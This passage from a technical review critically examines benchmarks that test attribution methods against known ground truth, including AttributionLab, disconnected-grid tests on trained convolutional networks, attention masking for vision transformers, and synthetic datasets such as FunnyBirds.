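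Extremal perturbation searches for a region of fixed size that preserves the output when everything else is blurred. Its recall was higher than its precision, which Zhang and colleagues blamed on an unsuitable region size. They had set it to 10% of the image, and if the winning colour covers less than that, the region must include irrelevant pixels. Blurring also mixes patch colours with the background, producing colours the network wasn't designed to handle, so the score partly reflects the Unseen Data Effect.

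The results were rather different for the white-pixel counter, where integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation achieved the best possible precision and recall on nearly all images. The black baseline was correct for that network, since black pixels add nothing to its count. IBA had the second-best F1 score for the winning colour in the colour task, but on the counter it did worse than every other method except two controls, a random map and a constant one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that IBA's cross-entropy training objective suits a classifier better than a network that outputs a single number.

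### Testing the usual faithfulness metrics

Researchers can also use a known ground truth to test the metrics they use when they don't have one. Deletion is the usual removal check, applied pixel by pixel from the highest score down. Insertion adds the pixels in the same order to an empty canvas and measures how quickly the predicted probability rises. Sensitivity-N repeatedly changes N random pixels and correlates the change in the output with the sum of their attributions.

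Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each metric and compared each ranking with the one given by the F1 score. They used black as the replacement colour, which is standard practice. The first two columns of numbers below are the rank correlations they report, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last two were calculated with the standard formula from the ranks printed in their appendix.

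| Metric | Reported, with unseen-data effect | Reported, without | Recalculated, with | Recalculated, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

By either calculation, the metrics agree better with the ground truth when the effect is absent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the metrics can score attribution methods incorrectly because unfamiliar pixels also change the network's output.

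The comparison is flawed, however, because it uses a different ground truth for each model. For the model with the effect, AttributionLab ranks the methods by their F1 score on the positive ground truth, which covers only the winning colour. For the model without it, the paper uses the overall ground truth, which includes the rival colours. IBA drops from second place to last between the two rankings, as one would expect of a method that can't produce negative scores. The printed Deletion ranking is identical for both models, so its higher correlation must come from the F1 ranking. Correlating the metric rankings for the first model with the F1 ranking for the second gives 0.50, 0.67 and 0.40, which are close to the recalculated values without the effect, except for Insertion. This mixes two models, so it can't replace the missing comparison, but it suggests that the change of ground truth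 accounts for much of the difference.

It is also unclear what the second model was. Zhang and colleagues describe it in the main text as free of the effect, but the model they describe in the appendix, which has uniform counting weights, still has redundant channels and is still susceptible to the effect. They see no significant improvement in the correlations.

A black pixel disturbs the colour classifier for reasons unrelated to the pixel's importance, and this affects any metric that inserts black pixels. But the correlations are weak evidence of how much the disturbance changes the ranking of methods, even in this network.

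On the white-pixel counter, the metrics agreed almost perfectly with the ground truth, with correlations of 0.94 for Insertion, 0.98 for Deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. Removing 30 white pixels at once leaves the remainder unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the metrics to change one pixel at a time and check whether the output changed. The output changes exactly when the pixel was white, so the adapted metrics measure the ground truth almost directly, and close agreement was nearly guaranteed.

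### What a failure shows

Zhang and colleagues present the environment as a sanity check that can filter out unfaithful methods. They argue in the abstract that a method unfaithful in a simple controlled environment "can be unreliable in more complex scenarios". The abstract is the same in the 2023 workshop version.

Taken literally, this claim is modest and correct. The colour classifier is a convolutional network, so one clear failure on it refutes any assertion that a method is faithful for all convolutional networks. This result requires no assumption about trained networks. It is useful because the axioms behind several of these methods are stated for networks in general.

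A user who wants to explain a trained network needs evidence that a method's failure on the designed network would also occur on the trained one. The argument that a method which fails on a simple network will also fail on a complex one assumes that the simple network is easier to explain. The colour classifier is simple for a person who reads its design, but that doesn't make it easy for a method that relies on gradients.

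The integer detector shows why. Between whole numbers it rises in a straight line from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N, then falls back to 0 at N + 1. Everywhere else it is flat. Now follow integrated gradients from the background colour (20, 20, 20) to the orange (255, 127, 0). When a fraction t of the path remains, red is still 235t away from its target, green 107t and blue 20t. Near the end of the path, the colour detector therefore returns

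C = ReLU(1 − (235 + 107 + 20)t) = ReLU(1 − 362t)

This is zero until t falls below 1/362, so the detector responds only in the last 0.28% of the path, and its gradient is zero before that. The softmax shortens the useful part further, because it saturates once one colour has a few more pixels than the others.

An exact integral along a path from 0 to 1 would still capture the rise and, by completeness, give the orange pixel a total credit of 1 for its own detector. But a computer only samples the path. With 100 equal steps and a sample in the middle of each, the last sample is 1/200 before the end of the path, where the rise has not yet begun, so the pixel gets no credit. With 200 steps, one sample lands on the rise and its slope is applied to the whole step, which gives a credit of 362/200, or 1.81. With 300 steps, the credit is 1.21. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps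 for ordinary networks, but within that range the result here can miss the pixel altogether or overstate its credit by a fifth or more.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps they used to approximate the integral, so readers can't tell how much of the error comes from integrated gradients itself and how much from a rough approximation. Checking whether the scores sum to the change in the output would have helped separate the two.

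A trained network is unlikely to contain detectors this narrow. If a detector is two units away from the colour it should recognise, its output is flat there, so gradient descent gets no signal to move it closer. Trained networks also tend to treat nearly identical shades alike, because photographs contain so many of them. Trained networks do have flat regions, and integrated gradients exists partly to deal with them, but this network is unusually flat in its response to small input changes, which gradient methods depend on.

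The white-pixel counter supports this reading. It has no colour detector in front of its counting layers, so its pixel count changes steadily along the path from black to white. Integrated gradients is nearly perfect on this network, even though its MLP is more elaborate. So a method's success on these two networks depends on particular design features, and the network's overall complexity seems to matter much less.

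Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that their findings carry over to trained networks. They applied the methods to VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and the maps from integrated gradients changed with the baseline. LIME's maps looked cleaner with SAM, both on VGG16 and on a vision transformer. The baseline result is solid because it only requires comparing maps of the same network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which pixels VGG16 uses, so there is no ground truth for the other results. The maps made with SAM also agree better with human perception, but that is only evidence that they are plausible.

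Good results need to be interpreted with the same care. DeepSHAP scored nearly perfectly on the white-pixel counter but confused signs in the colour classifier, and no finite set of designed networks covers everything that training might produce. A good result shows that a method can handle the kind of computation in that network. It is more informative about a trained network if there is independent reason to think that the trained network does something similar.

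AttributionLab is more convincing as a way to study why attribution methods fail than as a test for rejecting them. Zhang and colleagues can hold the network and images fixed, change only the baseline or the segmentation, and see how far the attribution map moves from a known answer. This identifies a cause of error, which a low score alone can't do. It also yields a hypothesis to test on trained networks, whereas discarding a method outright would require inferring that its results on this network hold for others.

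### Limits and later work

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the environment covers only images, convolutional networks and MLPs, and they leave other kinds of data and transformers to later work. Extending it is also laborious, because they designed every layer by hand for a particular task, and a new task needs a new design. For transformers, compilers that turn programs into weights automate part of this work.

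The nearest successor is *XAI-Units*, which uses a collection of small networks for tabular data instead of one image classifier. Each network is built around a single behaviour that an attribution method might mishandle. In one, a categorical feature cancels the effect of a continuous one, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, the weight of a feature depends on a category, as the importance of salary for a credit score might depend on age. A third tests whether methods give credit to a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero can't, because it gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline, which is also why it ignored background pixels in the colour classifier when the baseline was right.

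This design makes a failure easier to interpret, because each network isolates one kind of behaviour. The benchmark's developers also used these tests to find an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library, a use that doesn't require the networks to resemble trained ones. They provide trained counterparts of the handcrafted networks, so a user can check whether a result also holds for trained networks.

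Knowing exactly how a network works doesn't always determine the correct attribution. *XAI-Units* can build a network for any logical formula made of AND, OR and NOT, but it gives ground-truth scores only for plain AND and plain OR. For other formulas it uses infidelity, a metric based on perturbing the input. Another of its networks contains features that add the same amount to every logit. Because these features don't affect the probabilities, the benchmark counts any credit given to them as an error, even though they change each logit. As with the rival colours in *AttributionLab*, the correct attribution depends on which output one wants to explain.

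The benchmark's image and text tests are closer to the older practice. They use masks of the object in an image or the trigger in a text, and for images they assume that a trained model uses the object and ignores the background. Some newer benchmarks for tabular data don't fix the model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains an MLP on 20 features, of which only five determine the label in its linear dataset, and takes the ground truth from the rule that generated the labels. The trained networks classified about 921 of 1,000 test cases correctly on that dataset and about 840 on one with interactions between features. *AGOP-IxG* scores attributions only on correctly classified cases, but a network can classify a case correctly without following the rule.

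## The disconnected-grid test: trained networks in which some pixels cannot matter

When a network's weights are set by hand, we can know how much each pixel matters, but only in a network built for a toy task. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) instead take trained image classifiers and cut connections so that certain pixels have no path to a given output. A method that credits a disconnected pixel for that output is wrong, although we still don't know which of the remaining pixels matter.

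### Three ways to wire a grid

The networks are VGG11 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues select validation images that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence and arrange them in two-by-two grids. They then ask an attribution method to explain the class shown in one cell, and measure how much of the attribution falls inside that cell. If A⁺(p) is the positive attribution of pixel p, the localisation score is

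L = Σ A⁺(p) over the chosen cell / Σ A⁺(p) over the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. Negative attribution doesn't count, so a method could give disconnected pixels large negative attributions without lowering its score.

The three settings differ in which connections they cut. The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which comes from earlier work, cuts none. The network processes the whole grid, applies its classification layers at each location of the last feature maps, and averages the results into one logit per class. Each of the four cells shows a different class, so most of the attribution should fall in the chosen cell. But if the top left shows one breed of dog and the bottom right another, the second dog may raise the logit for the first breed, so a method that credits both dogs may be describing the network correctly.

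DiFull, the fully disconnected setting, removes this ambiguity. Each cell goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. This is equivalent to setting a kernel's weights to zero wherever it overlaps a neighbouring cell. No change to the other three cells can alter the logit of the top-left head, so gradients, occlusion and interventional Shapley values all assign those cells' pixels zero, whatever the baseline. The guarantee covers the logit, whereas the design of Zhou and colleagues constrained only the predicted class. The test also doesn't require deleting any pixels, so the network never processes a damaged image.

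DiFull grids also repeat the top-left cell's class in the bottom-right cell, using a different image. A method that highlights anything resembling the class will mark both cells, although only one can affect the logit. If it splits its attribution evenly between them, it scores 0.5.

In DiPart, the partly disconnected setting, the whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together, and only the heads are separate. Each location in the last feature maps depends on an area of the image called its receptive field. Near a border this area extends into the next cell, so a method may be right to credit pixels there. Rao and colleagues consider DiPart more natural than DiFull because it changes less of the network. Its results were very similar to DiFull's, with only a narrow strip of stray attribution around the chosen cell. But the receptive field of a deep network can be larger than a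 cell, so even pixels beyond that strip are not strictly guaranteed to be irrelevant.

### Results by method

Rao and colleagues produced 2,000 attribution maps per method in each setting and published the scores as box plots. The gradient methods, which include integrated gradients and input × gradient (each pixel multiplied by its gradient), did poorly on GridPG when applied to the input pixels. Positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. The same methods scored perfectly or almost perfectly on DiFull.

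Any method that multiplies by the gradient or integrates it passes DiFull automatically, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero everywhere and the method therefore returns zero. Occlusion also passes almost by definition, except when its window straddles a border. For these methods, DiFull is mainly a check on the implementation.

RISE did badly in every setting. It hides parts of the image with random masks and credits each pixel according to the outputs when that pixel is visible, so an irrelevant pixel gets credit whenever a relevant one is visible at the same time. Using more masks doesn't fix this, because in the standard form of RISE a pixel with no influence still receives the average output over all masks. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks and got similar results with 6,000 in some of the experiments.

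Grad-CAM's failure is the most informative. It localised well on GridPG at the last convolutional layer, but on DiFull it highlighted both copies of the repeated class. Suppose a single feature map responds to dogs, with values of (1, 0, 0, 1) in the four cells. The top-left logit depends only on the first cell, so its gradients are (0.4, 0, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages these to 0.1 and multiplies the whole map by 0.1, giving (0.1, 0, 0, 0.1) and a localisation score of 0.5. Multiplying each value by its own gradient instead gives (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 1. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, which also use one weight per map, also highlighted both copies. Layer-CAM, which weights each location separately, did not.

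How much this error matters in practice depends on the network. In an unmodified ResNet18, global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of a logit is the same at every location. Averaging the gradient therefore loses nothing, and Grad-CAM at that layer can't make this error. The error appears on DiFull because the rewiring makes the head process locations differently. Rao and colleagues suggest the error could matter for models that learn to rely on a fixed region of the image.

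In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), the same researchers added five networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and found the same trends. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which was the best method overall and did well at every depth when it used a rule that passes relevance only through positive contributions. It localised poorly on GridPG, especially at the input, when its settings gave little or no extra weight to positive contributions.

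They also proved that this rule can credit pixels that have no influence. They add two neurons to a DiFull network. One sums the activations from the disconnected cells, the other computes the negative of that sum, and both feed into the next layer with equal weights. Their contributions cancel, so the network still computes the same function. Suppose the permitted cell contributes 2 to a neuron in the next layer, and the new neurons contribute +50 and −50. The rule ignores the −50 and assigns 50/52 of the relevance, or 96%, to the disconnected cells. Training is unlikely to produce exact cancellation on this scale, but the example shows that a good DiFull score for this method may not hold for another network that computes the same function.

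### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally attributes a prediction to activations in the last convolutional layer, whereas integrated gradients normally attributes it to the pixels. Grad-CAM thus explains only the classification head, which is a much easier task. To compare methods fairly, Rao and colleagues split the network into two functions, f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x)). They treated f_pre as fixed preprocessing and applied every method to f_explain.

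Most of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared. At the last layer, integrated gradients and input × gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. At the input layer, Grad-CAM and most of its relatives had median scores below that of a uniform map. A ranking that compares each method at its usual layer therefore partly reflects the choice of layer.

Resolution also accounts for some of the gap. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients with a Gaussian kernel 129 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide. After blurring, integrated gradients and last-layer Grad-CAM succeeded and failed on more of the same grids. The rank correlation between their GridPG scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152. Blurring helps because neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel, and the localisation score counts only what remains positive.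 It also spreads attribution across cell borders, which slightly lowers the DiFull score. Blurring did little for input × gradient on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations around zero.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a more recent result of this kind, using a pointing game that checks whether a map's highest value falls on the object. The leading methods' scores are closer together when all maps are averaged over the same blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, both on convolutional networks and on a vision transformer.

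### A dead zone in a trained network

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, build the cut into the network before training, whereas DiFull rewires a network after training. They start from VGG16, whose dense layers have separate weights for each location, so Grad-CAM's averaging can cause errors without any rewiring. In the first dense layer, they permanently set to zero all weights from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps. The receptive fields of the remaining feature-map rows cover all but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, so those pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut.

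They also prove a result for a simpler network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, at its random starting weights. The linear layer ignores the lower half of the feature maps. With more than 20 kernels, the expected Grad-CAM score at location (i, j) satisfies

E[score] ≥ (V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖₂

Here V is the number of kernels, τ² the variance of the weights, h × w the size of the feature maps and h′ × w′ their size after pooling. The vector m holds the pixels under the kernel at that location. The lower bound depends on location only through m, so the same content has the same lower bound in the ignored half as in the other. However, the average is positive even though the location's score is zero at least half the time. In a random network, the weighted sum that gives the score is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM replaces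 negative values with zero.

The evidence about trained networks comes from the VGG16 experiment. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone. They made one set by joining photographs and the other with an image generator. Their metric is the Euclidean norm of the attribution in the dead zone divided by the norm of the whole map. The last row was calculated from the dead zone's size.

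| Method | Joined photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |

The norm squares each score before adding, so these figures are not shares of the total attribution. A value of 22.7% means about 5% of the summed squares lie in the dead zone. Grad-CAM is clearly wrong there, but it still does much better than a uniform map, while EigenCAM does slightly worse than a uniform map.

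HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so it assigns no attribution to the dead zone. But it also assigns none to the rest of the image below the cut in the feature maps, leaving 61% of the image blank. This blank area includes pixels, covering 37% of the image, that can affect the output through the receptive fields of connected locations. The metric doesn't penalise their omission because it counts only false positives.

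DiFull also can't judge attributions within the requested cell. A method that always puts all its attribution on the cell's central pixel would score 1 on every grid without using the network. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe a good DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient.

### Cutting off patches in a transformer

Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to later work. There seems to be no published DiFull test on a vision transformer. In *DAVE* (2026), Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues report GridPG scores for four vision transformers, but they leave the grid cells connected. On one model, DeiT III, integrated gradients scored 31.7%, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers scored 53.8%, and their own gradient-based method scored 65.8%. These scores may not be comparable with Rao and colleagues'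 shares, because *DAVE* describes GridPG as checking whether the highest-scoring location falls on the object. GridPG's ambiguity is also worse for transformers, because attention can carry information between any two cells from the first layer on. Other recent comparisons, such as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), score maps against object outlines, and *HiLRP* (2026) notes that the field relies on such substitutes because it lacks ground truth.

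An attention mask could supply the missing guarantee. The mask adds −∞ to the score between any two patches in different cells before the softmax, which makes their attention weight exactly zero. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax would not be enough. Suppose a patch gives equal scores to itself and to one patch in another cell, so each weight is ½. Setting the second weight to zero leaves the first at ½. But if the other patch changes and its score rises by 2.2, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9, so the supposedly disconnected patch has reduced the remaining weight from ½ to 0.1.

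With the mask in every layer, no information can cross a border between cells. Each token starts with information from its own cell only, attention reads only from that cell, and the MLPs and layer normalisation work on each token separately. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which collects information from all patches for the final classification. A shared class token would reconnect the cells, so each cell needs its own. Each cell also needs the position embeddings of a single image, which tell the model where a patch lies.

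Under these conditions the model computes exactly what it would compute on four separate images, so the mask doesn't distort its computation. Language-model engineers already use this technique to save computation. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) puts several texts into one sequence and applies a mask of this form to keep the results consistent with separate runs. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) packs several images into one sequence for a vision transformer, and finds that the extra computation for attention becomes a smaller share of the total as the model grows.

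DiPart doesn't transfer as well to transformers. Without attention masks, separate classification heads don't guarantee that any pixel is disconnected from an output, since every token may already contain information from the whole grid. Limiting attention to neighbouring patches would restore something like a receptive field, which grows with each layer. *MaiT* (2022) uses such local masks, but it combines masked and unmasked attention heads in each layer, and one unmasked head is enough to reconnect the whole grid.

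One can also mask part of a single image, as in the dead-zone experiment. *Masked Attention as a Mechanism for Improving Interpretability of Vision Transformers* (2024) removes background patches from microscope slides this way. *Cloak* (2026) hides the patches that show a robot's gripper, in every attention layer, and notes that this is equivalent to dropping them. The guarantee is again exact, as long as the final classification also ignores the masked patches. But a model trained on complete images may behave differently when a quarter of the patches are missing. Training with the mask avoids that problem, but the model being explained is then a different one. The loss of accuracy gives a rough idea of how different it is.

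The masked grid leaves the model intact, but many methods would pass the test automatically. Gradients between cells are zero, as before. Attention rollout leaves out the MLPs and gives the same map for every class, but it would also pass, because the product of attention matrices with no entries between cells has none either. The methods that could fail are those that apply one weight across all patches, as Grad-CAM does, and those that estimate importance from random masks.

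## Synthetic data with removable parts: images, tables and time series

A disconnected grid shows which pixels cannot matter, but it doesn't measure how much the others matter. Removing part of an input measures this directly. If removing a bird's beak lowers the bird logit by 3, the beak contributed 3 to that logit in that image. On photographs the measurement is unreliable, because something else has to fill the gap. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of filler strongly affects how attribution methods rank under deletion and insertion. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that the usual ways of removing pixels often fail to separate real attribution methods from randomly generated maps. With computer-rendered images, a researcher can avoid the problem by rendering the scene again without the part.

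### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used this idea to build *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of cartoon birds. Each bird has a neutral body and five removable parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 sets of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These allow 2,592 combinations, and the researchers picked 50 at random as the classes. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary between images. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

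The networks are also trained on incomplete birds. Half the training images lose a random number of parts, from none to all five. The target for an incomplete bird gives equal probability to every class that has all the remaining parts. Because training includes birds without beaks, a drop in the network's output when the beak is removed can't be explained by the image being unlike the training data.

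In the main faithfulness test, single deletion, Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and record how far the target class's logit falls. They add up the attribution inside each part and calculate the rank correlation between the five sums and the five drops. Other tests check whether the parts a method marks as important are enough to preserve the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the method also marks parts that don't matter. A further test uses explanations for two wrong classes that each share two parts with the bird, and checks whether each explanation favours the two parts that its class shares.

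The published single-deletion score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation. The table lists ρ, calculated from the published scores, so 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
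| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Input × gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.52 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | – | – | 0.48 |

These correlations are low, although the networks classified at least 98% of the test birds correctly. Most methods did much better at finding which parts mattered than at ranking them. Integrated gradients, for instance, scored between 0.85 and 0.94 on the tests of preserving and removing important parts. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably convey relative importance, or that one score per region is too simple to describe the network.

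The design of the dataset may also contribute. With only 50 classes among 2,592 combinations, most birds are recognisable with any one part missing. If the classes are a random draw, a bird still fits a single class about 86% of the time after losing its tail and about 96% of the time after losing its eyes. In those cases the training target doesn't change, so a perfect classifier would give the same probabilities with and without the part. The logits can still fall by different amounts for different parts. Those amounts are real properties of the network, but their order may have little to do with how the network decides on a class.

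Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) later adapted single deletion to ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide each photograph into patches and blank out one at a time. To get the network used to blank patches, they first fine-tune it on images, half of which have one random patch missing. On test images with the most damaging patches deleted, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 42% before fine-tuning and 54% after, while its accuracy on complete images stayed at 76–77%. Fine-tuning removed about a third of the original drop, which suggests that a good part of the drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar. The network may also have learned to depend less on any single patch, in which case the test applies to a somewhat different network from the original.

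### Removal in silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the FunnyBirds approach to other kinds of data. They define the importance of component Sⱼ as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x ∖ Sⱼ)

where f is the model's output and x ∖ Sⱼ is the input with the component removed. This ground truth concerns the model and not the rule behind the data, so it exists even when the model is inaccurate. That matters here, because their time-series model has an F1 score of only 0.63. What removal means differs in each of their three domains.

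For binary images, they turn each bird into a white silhouette on black. This leaves 47 of the 50 classes, because some differed only in colour. They remove a part by setting its pixels to black. If applied literally, this rule differs from removal in FunnyBirds. A wing often lies in front of the body, and rendering the bird without the wing reveals the body, whereas blacking out the wing's pixels leaves a wing-shaped hole. The drop in the output then includes the effect of the hole, and the training images may not have contained any such holes. The network is a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, and they trained only its final layers.

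For time series, they trace the outline of the silhouette and record the distance of each point from a fixed centre. The beak becomes one stretch of the series and the tail another. To test a part, they remove it from the image, trace the outline again, and give the new series to the model. The model extracts features with random convolutional kernels (MultiRocket) and passes them to a linear classifier.

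The fixed centre keeps the distances comparable, but it doesn't keep each time step at the same place on the bird, although they argue that it does. Suppose a tail takes up steps 300 to 500 of the outline, and without it the outline needs only 80 steps to cover the gap. Everything after the tail then comes 120 steps earlier, and the series needs 120 more steps of padding at the end. The shift and the padding may also change the model's output, but the ground truth attributes the whole change to the tail.

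The tabular data has three features, each of which takes one of 101 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

and the model is a small MLP with an F1 score of 0.98. Here "removal" means lowering a feature by one step. This needs no baseline, and the altered case stays on the grid of values used for training. But a feature lowered from 0.90 to 0.89 is still almost entirely present, so the test measures sensitivity to a small change.

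### Results in the three domains

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for stretches of a time series. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP work backwards from a baseline, and LORE learns rules from artificial cases generated near the input. Only LIME and KernelSHAP, the regression version of SHAP, were tested in all three domains.

The main metric, SIM, treats the attribution and the ground truth as two distributions and sums the smaller of the two values at each position. Identical distributions score 1 and distributions without overlap score 0.

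| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, region version | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, window version | – | 0.424 | – |

On silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depends on the metric. LIME has the lowest SIM but the best results on the other two metrics, one of which measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels that LIME and KernelSHAP use, which separate the bird from the background. The bird is white on black, so it can be found without any knowledge of the network, and LIME's low SIM suggests that it failed to identify which parts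 of the bird mattered.

The scores also vary widely between images. The standard deviation for integrated gradients is 0.43, close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38. At least two-thirds of the images must have scored below 0.2 or above 0.8. The scores above 0.8 are surprising, because gradient maps usually vary from pixel to pixel while the ground truth gives every pixel in a part the same value. The paper doesn't explain them, so the small lead of the gradient methods is hard to interpret.

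KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on time series seems to reflect a problem with the set-up more than a flaw in Shapley values. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the series would score far higher, so KernelSHAP must have placed nearly all its attribution on a few time steps or in the wrong places. A likely cause, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also suggest, is that it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. T-SHAP, which groups the steps, did much better.

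They infer from RISE's lead that perturbation methods are particularly well suited to sequences. But all five methods they tried on time series perturb the input, so they had no other kind of method to compare them with.

On tables, the gradient scores almost perfectly because of how removal is defined. A step of 0.01 changes a smooth function by roughly 0.01 times its gradient, and the factor of 0.01 cancels when SIM compares shares. Integrated gradients instead measures the effect of raising each feature from zero to its present value.

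The difference can be large. Take the sum of sines before the threshold, at the point (0.9, 0.3, 0.3). The shares of the total credit are then as follows:

| Feature | One-step ground truth | Gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 74% |
| x₂ = 0.3 | 54% | 54% | 17% |
| x₃ = 0.3 | 27% | 27% | 9% |

The first feature contributes most of the sum, but its sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change there has little effect. The gradient scores 0.99 and integrated gradients 0.45, although both are exact. Shapley values with a baseline of zero equal integrated gradients for this function, so they would also score 0.45. The tabular results therefore don't show that the gradient is the more faithful method.

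### Known locations and assumed use

Other recent testbeds put the informative feature in a known place and treat that place as the ground truth. This is easier than measuring the effect of removal, but it requires an assumption about what the model learned.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a Python package that generates time series of this kind. Each series is the sum of a background, such as random noise, and a class-specific pattern that is zero outside a recorded window. Its metrics include the share of the attribution that falls inside the window. The pattern's location is guaranteed, but users have to assume that a model with high accuracy relies on the pattern. Baer warns that this assumption fails if the generation process leaves other differences between the classes.

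The package's own example may contain such a difference. One class has a single positive pulse, the other has an oscillation, and the example asks for z-score normalisation, which sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A pulse raises the mean of its series, so if the package normalises each finished series separately, the background shifts below zero. An oscillation over complete cycles causes no such shift. A model could then tell the classes apart from the background alone, and a faithful attribution would score lower for showing this.

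In the hardest task of the tabular benchmark in *AGOP-IxG*, each of the three classes has a score: x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄. The label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The other 14 features are guaranteed to carry no information about the label. The benchmark counts any attribution to them as an error, on the assumption that the network ignores them.

This assumption may not hold. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data but 84% on the test data. *AGOP-IxG* explains the gap by label noise. But a network that gets every noisy training label right has memorised some of the noise, and the 14 uninformative features can help it recognise individual cases. Every method tested gave these features at least 40% of its attribution on this task, and some of that credit may be correct.

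The paper's own method attributed the least to the 14 features. It filters each gradient through an average over the training set, which could remove a real dependence along with random variation. Setting these features to their averages and checking whether the predictions change would help show whether the model depends on them.

For the dataset of shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* draws the backgrounds of all six classes from the same distribution and uses new ones for testing. Its networks, which include a transformer, reach about 99% accuracy, which they could not do without using the shape. The paper goes further and calls any attribution to the background "definitely an error".

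The backgrounds in FunnyBirds don't predict the class either, and Hesse and colleagues confirmed that birds stripped of all parts can't be classified above chance. Yet for one network, a B-cos network designed to be explainable, removing a background object lowered the target logit by at least 5% in 13% of cases. Features that are useless for the task can still affect the output, and a faithful map should show them when they do.

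*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses its dataset mainly to judge metrics that need no ground truth, and repeats the comparison on FunnyBirds. Average Drop, which measures how much the network's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted regions, agreed least with the ground truth on both datasets. Because the two datasets define ground truth differently, this result is more convincing than one that depends on assuming which pixels the network uses.

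### Does the ground truth favour removal methods?

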